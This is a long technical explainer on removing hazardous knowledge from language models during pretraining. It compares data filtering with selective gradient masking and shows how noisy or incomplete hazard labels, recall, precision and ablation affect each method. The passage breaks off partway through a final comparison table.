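# Data filtering versus selective gradient masking when hazard labels are noisy or incomplete

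## The two methods and the ways labels go wrong

Data filtering and selective gradient masking are two ways to train a language model that lacks a chosen body of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Both act during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows from a very large collection of text. Developers can also teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards ("unlearning"). But the knowledge tends to resurface with a clever prompt or a little further training, which is why Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for acting earlier.

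Acting earlier requires labels that mark which text is hazardous. Labeling billions of pages takes an automatic classifier, which makes mistakes. The harm from those mistakes depends on which of the two methods is used.

### Pretraining, loss and gradients

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 in 7 gives a loss of about 2, 1 in 20 gives about 3, and assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens gives nearly 11.

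For each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the model learns through the accumulation of these adjustments. Selective gradient masking sets the gradient of chosen parameters to zero for certain text, so that text doesn't change those parameters.

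### What each method does

The forget set is the text containing knowledge the model should lack, and the retain set is the text it should still learn well. The aim is a high loss on the forget set and a low loss on the retain set. The loss on the forget set only needs to be as high as that of a model that never saw that text, because raising it further doesn't remove more knowledge.

Data filtering is the simpler method. A classifier scores the training text, and the developer removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered whole documents in *Deep Ignorance* to keep biothreat-related biology out of a model. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in two ways. In one, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces the tokens,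 so the model never reads them. Whether the developer filters documents or tokens, hazardous text that the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the model learns from it as it does from any other text.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) keeps the flagged text in the training data but restricts where in the network the model stores what it learns from that text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the family of methods to which SGTM belongs, in which the label on a piece of text determines which parameters that text may update. In the version developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a small part of every layer is reserved for hazardous knowledge, and flagged text updates only that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero (ablation), which removes what they had learned.

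Cloud and colleagues give absorption as a reason not to simply filter, even with usable labels. Absorption is the hypothesis that once flagged text has specialised the reserved parameters, most of what the model learns from unflagged hazardous text is also stored there.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 are hazardous. Recall is the share of the hazardous documents that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that are hazardous. The false positive rate is the share of the 990,000 harmless documents that the classifier flags.

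Suppose a classifier has 98% recall and 44% precision, the figures O'Brien and colleagues measured for a keyword blocklist. Out of 10,000 hazardous documents, it catches 9,800 and misses 200. Those 9,800 make up 44% of everything it flags, so it flags 9,800 / 0.44, or about 22,273 documents, of which about 12,473 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
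| Harmless | 12,473 | 977,527 | 990,000 |
| Total | 22,273 | 977,727 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 12,473 / 990,000, or about 1.3%, which sounds much better than 44% precision even though both figures reflect the same false positives.

If recall falls from 98% to 80%, the classifier misses 2,000 hazardous documents instead of 200. The share of hazardous documents it misses rises tenfold, from 2% to 20%, so that share is usually a better number to watch than recall.

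Precision depends on how common hazardous text is. With the same 98% recall and 1.3% false positive rate, the classifier's precision rises to about 98% on a corpus where 36% of the documents are hazardous, because there is less harmless text to flag by mistake. The blocklist's 44% precision was measured on a test set that was about 36% hazardous. Its precision on ordinary web text would be different, and the invented corpus uses the 44% figure only for the arithmetic.

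Most classifiers output a score, so developers can lower the threshold to catch more hazardous text, though this also causes more false alarms. Missed documents work against the aim for the forget set, and false alarms work against the aim for the retain set. Shilov and colleagues worry most about missed documents, because larger models learn more from each example and might develop a dangerous ability from the small amount of hazardous text that remains.

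### Four label problems

Using recall and precision means assuming that every document is either hazardous or harmless, and that someone knows which. Real text doesn't always fit these assumptions, and the term "label error" covers at least four different problems.

The simplest labeling error is the missed document, which the classifier fails to flag even though the whole text is hazardous. This may happen because the document is an informal forum post and the classifier was trained on journal articles. The 200 documents in the table are missed documents.

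A hazardous passage can also sit inside a harmless document. If the whole document gets a single label, a developer must either keep the passage or lose the harmless text around it. Even short passages can matter a good deal. Rathi and Radford note that researchers could get basic French out of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, although its training documents were in English with only occasional snippets of French. One response is to label individual tokens instead of whole documents.

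Related text contains no hazardous passage but still teaches part of the hazard. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that making vaccines and making biological weapons draw on overlapping knowledge. A developer who keeps the vaccine papers therefore also keeps some of what a weapon-maker needs. Keeping such text may not be a mistake by the classifier's own definition. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise medical knowledge, and they concede that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. A classifier with perfect recall would leave that text in place, because recall covers only text that meets the classifier's definition.

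When the classifier wrongly flags harmless text, the model ends up knowing less about harmless subjects under either method. The word "virus", for example, is used in both virology and computer security. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues includes "bioinformatics" and "in situ hybridisation", and two listed terms are enough to flag a document, so a harmless paper on wheat genetics could be flagged. Filtering removes the paper from the training data. SGTM trains only the reserved parameters on it, and ablation then erases what the model learned from it.

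### Random and systematic errors

Two classifiers with the same recall can fail in different ways. Suppose the 10,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus cover five subjects, with 2,000 documents on each, and recall is 80%.

If the errors are random, every hazardous document has the same one-in-five chance of being missed, so the training data contains about 400 unflagged and 1,600 flagged documents on each subject. If the errors are systematic, they cluster in particular kinds of text. In the extreme case, the classifier flags every document on four subjects and none on the fifth, which still gives 80% recall and 2,000 missed documents.

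A filtered model learns a little about all five subjects if the labeling errors are random, or one subject in full if the labels miss that whole subject. Which is worse depends on the subject. The pattern of errors matters more for SGTM, because absorption relies on missed text resembling flagged text closely enough to use the same reserved parameters. With random errors, there are about four flagged documents on the same subject for every missed one. When a whole subject is missed, there are none, so absorption can work only through whatever that subject shares with the other four. An experiment that hides labels at random therefore tests SGTM under favorable conditions, and a good result may not carry over to a classifier that consistently misses one kind of text.

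Real classifiers are likely to have blind spots. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled examples came almost entirely from scientific papers, and they note that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a language model rewrite papers in such formats to widen the classifier's training data, which should help, although the content still comes from papers. Rathi and Radford describe their own token labels as "noisy in systematic ways".

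Even so, most of the controlled experiments use random errors, including the one in which Rathi and Radford flip labels to see how much harm noise does. An experimenter who starts from correct labels and hides some at random can set the missing share to any exact value. Shilov and colleagues do this with Spanish stories in a bilingual corpus, and Roland and colleagues withhold half of all labels. But hiding labels this way produces only missed documents, so it provides little evidence about stray passages or related text. Shilov and colleagues include those in a second experiment on Wikipedia, where each article has one topic label and an article labeled as medicine may well contain biology. The errors there are more realistic, but nobody knows how many there are.

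### Putting losses on a common scale

Every study reports losses, but raw losses are hard to compare because the same gap can represent a small or a very large difference in the data and computation needed. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly. Shilov and colleagues explain that going from 10 to 9 takes little data and computation, because a model at that level is close to guessing, while going from 3 to 2 takes far more.

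The remedy is compute-adjusted loss, which converts a model's loss into the amount of training compute (the arithmetic done in training) that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, would need to reach the same loss. Researchers first measure how the ordinary model's loss on a subject falls as compute increases. The curve is usually close to a power law, loss = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. The researchers then find the filtered or ablated model's loss on this curve and read off C.

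Suppose an ordinary model trained with the full 100 units of compute reaches a loss of 2.50 on hazardous text, and each tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by a quarter. Two treated models then score as follows.

| Model | Loss on hazardous text | Equivalent compute | Compute ratio | Compute penalty | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.50 | 100 | 1 | 0% | 1× |
| Treated, A | 3.13 | 10 | 0.10 | 90% | 10× |
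| Treated, B | 3.91 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 100× |

The last three columns express the same comparison in three ways. Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio r, which is the equivalent compute divided by the ordinary model's compute. Shilov and colleagues use the compute penalty, 1 − r, and Rathi and Radford use the compute slowdown, 1/r. Model B's loss gap to the ordinary model is slightly more than twice model A's, but its compute slowdown is ten times as large. A developer wants a low ratio on the forget set and a ratio near 1 on the retain set. The ratio can exceed 1 (a negative penalty) when a treated model does better than the ordinary one, for instance because filtering freed up training time for other subjects.

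These numbers may not be directly comparable, because Roland and colleagues draw the curve from a single model size as it trains, while the other two groups draw it across models of several sizes. A ratio of 0.10 in one paper need not equal a 90% penalty in another. A forget ratio well above zero isn't necessarily a failure, because much of what lowers the loss on any subject is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which a model learns from harmless text. In an experiment with small models and children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that models trained without the removed topics still had an average forget ratio of 0.78 on those topics. It therefore makes sense to judge a treated model against a perfectly filtered one.

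Ablation, which zeroes parameters, can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to relevant words. This raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. To correct for this in their main comparisons, Shilov and colleagues fit one small adjustment per token after training, for both the ablated and the filtered models.

### Why the experiments use stand-ins

These studies try to remove a harmless body of knowledge. None tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because most of the models are too small to show such an ability even with nothing removed. Cloud and colleagues removed children's stories that mention trees or forests from a 28-million-parameter model. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters and biology from one of 254 million. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying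 to keep biology. Roland and colleagues removed story topics, and then removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code from models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to testing actual hazardous knowledge. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models are large enough to score above chance on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons. But that test is also a proxy, because it consists of factual questions that are harmless to answer.

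Stand-ins also differ from real hazards in how common they are and how easily they can be distinguished from other text. Spanish makes up about 60% of the tokens in the bilingual experiment, and Spanish stories contain many words that English stories don't. Biology makes up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, which Shilov and colleagues think is more than a real hazard would. Roland and colleagues use four rarer technical subjects, each about 0.25% of the training text, and the virology papers share much of their vocabulary with the harmless biology a developer would want to keep.

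## Filtering with imperfect classifiers

A filter's published accuracy is measured on a test set, which may differ greatly from the web pages the filter has to sort. The best-documented filtering pipeline is from O'Brien and colleagues.

### A keyword search and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats. They gave 15,231 of these to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and asked it to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, they used the same model to remove terms unrelated to biological risk. Finally, they discarded terms too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

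The filter works in two stages. First, a text search counts the terms in each document. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web corpus, go straight into the training data, and this step takes almost no computation. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model (ModernBERT-Large) that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in chunks, and the team removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold this low, a document stays in only if the classifier rates every chunk as almost certainly harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

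The team's strong filter removes every document the keyword search catches, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in annealing, a short final phase on higher-quality text. Adding the classifier during annealing reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

### What the 98% and 44% measure

Without the classifier, the keyword search had 98% recall and 44% precision on a test set of scientific papers (with rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles) and web documents that Llama labelled. O'Brien and colleagues report precision and recall for the papers alone and for the whole test set, and the number of documents flagged in each part can be calculated from these percentages.

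| Part of the test set | Hazardous | Of these, flagged | Harmless | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 9,782 | about 9,590 | 12,884 | about 6,860 |
| Web documents | 1,027 | all | 6,637 | all |

The team drew the test's web documents from those the search had already flagged, so the search flagged all of them again. The 98% recall therefore doesn't measure how well the search works on web text. All of the roughly 194 misses are among the papers and their rewrites, which resemble the papers that supplied the keywords.

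Nobody labelled a sample of the roughly 375 million web documents that the search let through. If one in a thousand of them were hazardous, recall on web text would be about 91%. If one in a hundred were, it would be about 51%.

The 44% precision doesn't apply to web text either, but the same data give a better estimate. Across its training and test sets, the team used Llama to label about 74,900 web documents that the search had flagged, and Llama labeled 8,538 of them hazardous. If the sample was representative and its labels were accurate, the search's precision on web text is about 11%. Since the search flagged 8.42% of the corpus, hazardous documents would make up a little under 1% of it. This is consistent with the 0.94% of the corpus removed by a version of the filter with the classifier's threshold at 0.5.

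So the strong filter probably discarded about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. This hardly reduced the models' general ability. The next table gives scores on two forms of WMDP-Bio, the test of biology related to biological weapons, and an average over four tests of general ability. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt includes all four answers, and the team left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the cloze form, the model scores each answer separately. Random guessing gives about 25% on either form.

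| Main phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters brought the cloze score down to about chance. The differences between them are small. Most of the spread in the general average comes from LAMBADA, a reading test where scores ranged from 47% to 54%. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the largest drop was under two points.

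Filtering did little damage partly because the team had plenty of text. It needed only slightly more than one pass through the remaining data to train its filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Losing harmless documents would matter more to a developer who is already short of good text.

The multiple-choice scores stayed around ten points above chance. This could be due to documents the filter missed, knowledge of ordinary biology, or skill at spotting plausible answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

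### A classifier that did well only on its test

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic faced a gap between test data and the training corpus when they set out to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce hazardous examples, and Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones.

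The team scored its classifiers by F1, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team ran the small model on everything and tried Sonnet as a second step.

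The language model trained on data filtered with that combination did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on data filtered by the small model alone, although the combination should have filtered at least as well. The team suspects that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a short written definition captures less about harm than labelled examples do. Adding a list of hazardous names to the small model's flags made no consistent difference.

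The small model alone gave the best filter. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless ability. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, and two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. The team read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the intended material. This checked the filter's precision, but how much hazardous text it missed in the real corpus remains unknown, so an F1 of 0.94 is compatible with a filter that leaves most of the knowledge in place.

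### Filtering documents or tokens

Rathi and Radford trained two classifiers to recognise medical text, one for documents and one for individual tokens. The token classifier makes the better filter, even though it had a lower F1 on web text (0.894, against 0.941 for the document classifier).

A language model can label documents by judging whether each page is medical. Tokens are harder to label because their labels depend on the surrounding sentence. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of them very strongly, or if it activated one and was next to a token already counted as medical. The second rule captures whole phrases,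 such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword approach would catch only the noun. They then trained a classifier, which takes much less compute to run, to reproduce these labels across the full corpus.

The scores of 0.941 and 0.894 measure agreement with two different sets of labels, so they can't be used to rank the filters. Even a correctly labeled document can contain text that should be kept. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical according to the autoencoder's labels. Document filtering also removes the other half, which is harmless text.

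Medical text is also spread thinly through the rest of the corpus. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so contain a small amount. After a filter removes 18% of documents, at least 59% of the original documents therefore remain with some medical text in them. Some of the tokens counted as medical will be false positives, but the pattern explains why a nearly perfect document classifier can still let medical text through.

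To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied each classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the rest. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with blanks gave a compute slowdown of more than 7,000× on medicine, compared with about 30× for document filtering. Those largest models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their accuracy fell slightly on biology questions and didn't change on other subjects.

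A later comparison suggests the benefit is less clear for neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated both kinds of filtering on the same corpus, with nearly the same definition of medicine. They reported the loss on correct answers to exam questions relative to an unfiltered model.

| 521-million-parameter model | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other questions |
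|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| Token filtering | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |

Token filtering damaged both medicine and biology nearly twice as much as document filtering did, so the ratio of medical to biological damage hardly changed. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss over a range of thresholds, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tried one setting of each, removing 20% of tokens by document and 15% individually. But it does suggest that much of what token filtering offers in practice is more damage to medicine, with more damage to biology as well.

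Their document classifier also shows that F1 scores can be hard to compare. It scored 0.78 on a random sample of the corpus, well below Rathi and Radford's 0.941 for much the same task. The classifiers and annotators differ, and the share of medical documents in the two test sets may differ too, which would affect precision and therefore F1. A developer can't tell from the two scores alone which filter would leave less medicine in the training data.

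### Flipping labels at random

These comparisons don't show how much a given amount of labeling error weakens filtering, because the filters differ in more than their error rates. Rathi and Radford isolated the effect of error by taking the labels from their best token classifier and flipping each one with a fixed probability, so that some medical tokens were labeled "harmless" and some harmless tokens were labeled "medical". For each flip rate, they trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text and measured the compute slowdown on medicine.

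The classifier was already wrong about 11% of the time, judged against the autoencoder's labels. Flipping labels adds errors and occasionally corrects one by accident. For a classifier with accuracy a and a flip rate r, the combined error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, this simplifies to 0.11 + 0.78r. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%, and flipping half the labels raises it to 50%, at which point they carry no information.

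Filtering became much less effective as errors increased, and most of the loss came at low error rates. The slowdown followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divides it by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% has the same proportional effect as going from 22% to 44%, although the second step adds twice as many errors.

Scattered errors are damaging even when recall is high. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 tokens are medical and the original labels are perfect. Flipping one label in ten at random lets 20 medical tokens through and removes 80 harmless ones. Recall is still 90%, but filtering a billion tokens this way would leave 20 million medical tokens for the model to learn from. Because the errors are random, those tokens would cover every part of medicine.

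The experiment changes recall and precision together, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from missed medical text and how much from lost harmless text. The slowdown is on medicine, which suggests that the missed text is the main cause. The curve also starts at 11% error, where it is steepest, so the experiment doesn't measure what perfect labels would achieve. The results imply that a developer with a decent classifier has a lot to gain by improving it.

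In a second experiment, Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each classifier they had built along the way, from an off-the-shelf model with an F1 of 0.812 to the final one at 0.894. They set every threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so that no classifier could do better simply by deleting more. The more accurate classifiers generally gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

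### Trading precision for recall

A developer who can't improve the classifier can still lower its threshold. Rathi and Radford argue that with enough compute, this can work even when the classifier is poor. A very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. They conclude in their abstract that filtering can be robust to noisy labels "with sufficient pretraining compute".

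They tested the idea by training models of up to 521 million parameters with increasingly strict filtering thresholds. As the models grew, stricter filtering moved them closer to the desired high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. It also made them worse in all areas, so a developer who filters this way needs a larger training run to recover the lost ability.

This experiment used their best classifier, so the claim about poor classifiers remains untested. The amount of harmless text that a strict threshold removes depends heavily on how well the classifier separates it from hazardous text. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for hazardous text follow the same curve shifted upward. If the shift is 3, a threshold that catches 99% of hazardous text also removes about 25% of harmless text. If the shift is only 1.5,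 a threshold with the same recall removes about 80%. A developer with the weaker classifier would have to rebuild a model's general ability from the remaining fifth of the harmless text, and more compute would not replace what was removed.

Lowering the threshold also doesn't fix the classifier's confident mistakes. It catches hazardous text that scored just below the old threshold, but a hazardous document in a format the classifier has never seen may score close to zero and survive any threshold that leaves a usable corpus. Nor does it fix randomly flipped labels, because the flips are unrelated to the tokens' scores. One of Rathi and Radford's experiments adds label noise at a fixed threshold and the other changes the threshold without adding noise, so neither shows how well a lower threshold works with noisy labels.

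Larger models learn more from the hazardous text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse in sufficiently capable models. In their experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as model size increased, but those experiments used the classifier's ordinary threshold.

The best evidence for favoring recall is probably the keyword search of O'Brien and colleagues. Its precision on web text was only about 11%, by the estimate above, yet the 6.9-billion-parameter models kept nearly all their general ability. However, the search removed only about 8% of documents. When a hazard makes up 1% of the corpus, a filter can raise many false alarms before it removes a large share of the text. Rathi and Radford's strictest setting, by contrast, removed half of all tokens. Accepting low precision therefore looks sound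 when the hazard is rare and the classifier's errors mostly fall near the threshold. The stronger claim, that compute can make up for bad labels in general, is so far supported only by a plausible argument.

### Training on cheaper labels

The remaining option is to train a good classifier on poor labels. Rathi and Radford's autoencoder method needs a model with clear features for the hazardous subject, and a small model may have none for a subject as specialised as pathogen engineering. They therefore tried labels that are easier to obtain. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave each token the label of the document or sentence it came from.

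Most of the resulting token labels are crude, since even "the" and "Tuesday" count as medical in a medical document. The classifiers trained on them still came close to the one trained on labels assigned to individual tokens, presumably because such words appear just as often in harmless documents and only medical words are labeled consistently. Models of up to 521 million parameters trained on text filtered this way had a slightly worse trade-off between loss on medical text and loss on other text. They also improved less with size, which matters when filtering data for a much larger model.

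The other test used labels with systematic errors. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, giving them varying amounts of correctly labelled data. They then used these classifiers to label new text and trained a 224-million-parameter model on those labels alone, which risked reproducing the weak classifiers' mistakes. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, but consistently less accurate at labelling documents. This may be because the same documents supply far more token labels than document labels, so errors in token labels are more likely to average out.

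This is encouraging for token filtering. The weak classifiers made mistakes because they were small, and a larger model can correct such mistakes. But it has no basis for correcting the original labels when they omit a whole category of hazardous text. The test also measured only the classifiers' accuracy, not how much medicine a language model would learn from text filtered with them.

All these methods depend on an annotator with better knowledge of the subject than the model being trained. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 2 9B are far more capable than a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Developers of the most capable models have no such annotator, and Rathi and Radford do not determine how capable the annotator needs to be.

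### What perfect labels would leave behind

Even a filter that made no mistakes would keep related text that teaches part of a hazard. Removing that text requires filtering more broadly. Shilov and colleagues did this with a stricter Wikipedia filter that also removed subjects close to biology, and it produced more forgetting.

An experiment with image generators suggests how large the remainder can be. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each resulting model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit an unsafe image, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results.

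| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 0% | 16.6% |

Removing every flagged image lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points, from 20.6% for the unfiltered collection. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1% of the time.

The "0%" collection may still have contained unsafe images that the classifier missed. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by running three more classifiers and discarding an image if any of the four flagged it. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, and the rate fell to 13.6%. Missed images therefore probably account for about 3 points of the remainder. We would expect this from the table, since most of the other three classifiers flagged about 1% of the original "clean" images as unsafe, and a 1.2% share of unsafe images had raised the rate by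 4 points. Missed images can't plausibly account for the other 13.6 points.

Some of the remaining unsafe output came from the text encoder, a separate model that interprets the prompt for the image generator and had already learned from other data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to ignore unsafe content lowered the rate to 9.6%. For the rest, Friedrich and colleagues point to the generator's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe whole. The measured rate also depends on the classifier. For the model trained on the 0% collection, the four classifiers gave rates from about 9% to 19%.

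How far this carries over to text depends on the hazard. An image model can combine parts it learned from innocent pictures into a scene of self-harm, but a language model can't assemble the name of a particular mutation in this way if no training document mentions it. There are signs of this difference in the image results, where nudity and sexual content closely followed the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. The near-chance exam scores that Rathi and Radford report also suggest that filtering works well on factual knowledge. It may work less well on hazards that consist of reasoning from widely taught science, and better labels wouldn't help with those.

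### Using the removed text against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds a second defence to a document filter. It first removes the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions worse on the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

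At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed roughly 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. The method also weakens some abilities the model was meant to keep. Relative to the unfiltered model, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, and the loss on other questions rose by 0.16, compared with 0.03.

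Classifier errors affect this method in two ways. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and is left out of the reversed steps, so those steps can counteract it only if their effect spreads to text they didn't use. A harmless document wrongly ranked among the most medical does more harm than it would under filtering, because the model trains against its contents. Glarou and Jaggi therefore set a stricter threshold for the reversed steps, using only the 5% of the corpus ranked most medical. On a random sample of documents, that threshold had 94% precision and 51% recall, so the reversed steps omit about half of the medical documents. They did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown how well the method works with a worse one.

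## How selective gradient masking treats flagged, unflagged and missed text

Glarou and Jaggi's method trains the model against the text that a filter removes. SGTM instead trains the model on that text and stores what the model learns in reserved parameters. The details of the procedure determine how much of what the model learns from missed text is also stored there.

### The reserved part of each layer

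Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, and each layer adds an update to those numbers. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix W₁ to get a longer list of hidden units, applies a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a matrix W₂ to return to d numbers.

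Shilov and colleagues reserve 64 hidden units and one attention head in every layer for the forget set. For the MLP, this means splitting W₁ by columns and W₂ by rows:

```
W1 = [ W1_forget  W1_retain ]
W2 = [ W2_forget ; W2_retain ]

MLP(x) =  f(x·W1_forget + b1_forget)·W2_forget
        + f(x·W1_retain + b1_retain)·W2_retain
        + b2
```

Here b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that the MLP adds. The first line of the sum contains only reserved parameters, so setting them to zero removes that line and leaves the other lines unchanged.

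Attention splits the same way. Each head has its own matrices for reading the text (W_QKV) and its own rows of an output matrix (W_O), so reserving a head means reserving those weights. The sizes below are for the 64-million-parameter model in the Spanish experiment, where d is 512.

| Matrix | Full size | Reserved part |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 512 × 2,048 | 64 columns |
| W₂ | 2,048 × 512 | 64 rows |
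| W_QKV | three 512 × 16 matrices for each of 32 heads | the three matrices of one head |
| W_O | 512 × 512 | 16 rows |

This comes to about 98,000 parameters per layer and 1.2 million in all, or just under 2% of the model. In the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, the same 64 units and one head make up about 1.7%.

The embeddings, which turn each token into its first list of numbers, normally count as ordinary parameters. But in the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues let all text update them, because Spanish uses many tokens that never appear in the English stories. Flagged Spanish text therefore has some effect on the embeddings that ablation doesn't erase.

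### Three streams of training text

A filter sorts text into two groups, but SGTM uses three. Text that the classifier labels hazardous with high confidence goes into the flagged stream, text that it labels harmless with high confidence goes into a harmless stream, and everything else is unlabelled.

| Stream | Reserved parameters during prediction | Ordinary parameters | Reserved parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
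| Flagged | on | unchanged | updated |
| Unlabelled | on | updated | updated |
| Harmless | off | updated | unchanged |

In pseudocode:

```
for each batch of text:
    if the batch is harmless:
        predict with the reserved parameters temporarily at 0
    else:
        predict with the whole model
    compute the loss and all the gradients
    if the batch is flagged:
        set the gradients of the ordinary parameters to 0
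    update the parameters

after training:
    set the reserved parameters to 0
```

For flagged text, the published code (safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*) computes every gradient and then discards the unwanted ones just before the update. The ordinary parameters therefore still help to predict flagged text, so the reserved parameters can build on the grammar and vocabulary stored there instead of learning the language from scratch.

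The harmless stream prepares the model for ablation. Without it, the model could come to depend on the reserved parameters for harmless subjects and lose some of its knowledge of those subjects when the developer erases the parameters. Switching off the reserved parameters during this stream forces the rest of the network to process the text without them. It also makes their gradients zero, so this stream doesn't update them.

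Most harmless text doesn't need to go in the harmless stream. Shilov and colleagues put 25% of the English stories and 10% of the non-biology Wikipedia articles in that stream, and left the rest unlabelled.

SGTM has an advantage only if missed text lands in the unlabelled stream. If a hazardous document reaches the harmless stream, only the ordinary parameters learn from it, and everything they learn stays in the model. This never happens in the Spanish experiment, because the harmless stream contains only English. In the Wikipedia experiment, the harmless stream is a random tenth of the articles without a biology label, so it should contain about a tenth of the biology in those articles. A developer using SGTM therefore needs a small collection of very reliably harmless text as well as a classifier for hazardous text.

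### A missed document and a wrongly flagged one

A virology classifier might miss a forum post about altering a virus and flag a harmless paper on wheat genetics.

| | Filtering | SGTM during training | SGTM after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed forum post | Changes all parameters, and all of it stays | Changes ordinary and reserved parameters | Whatever the ordinary parameters learned stays |
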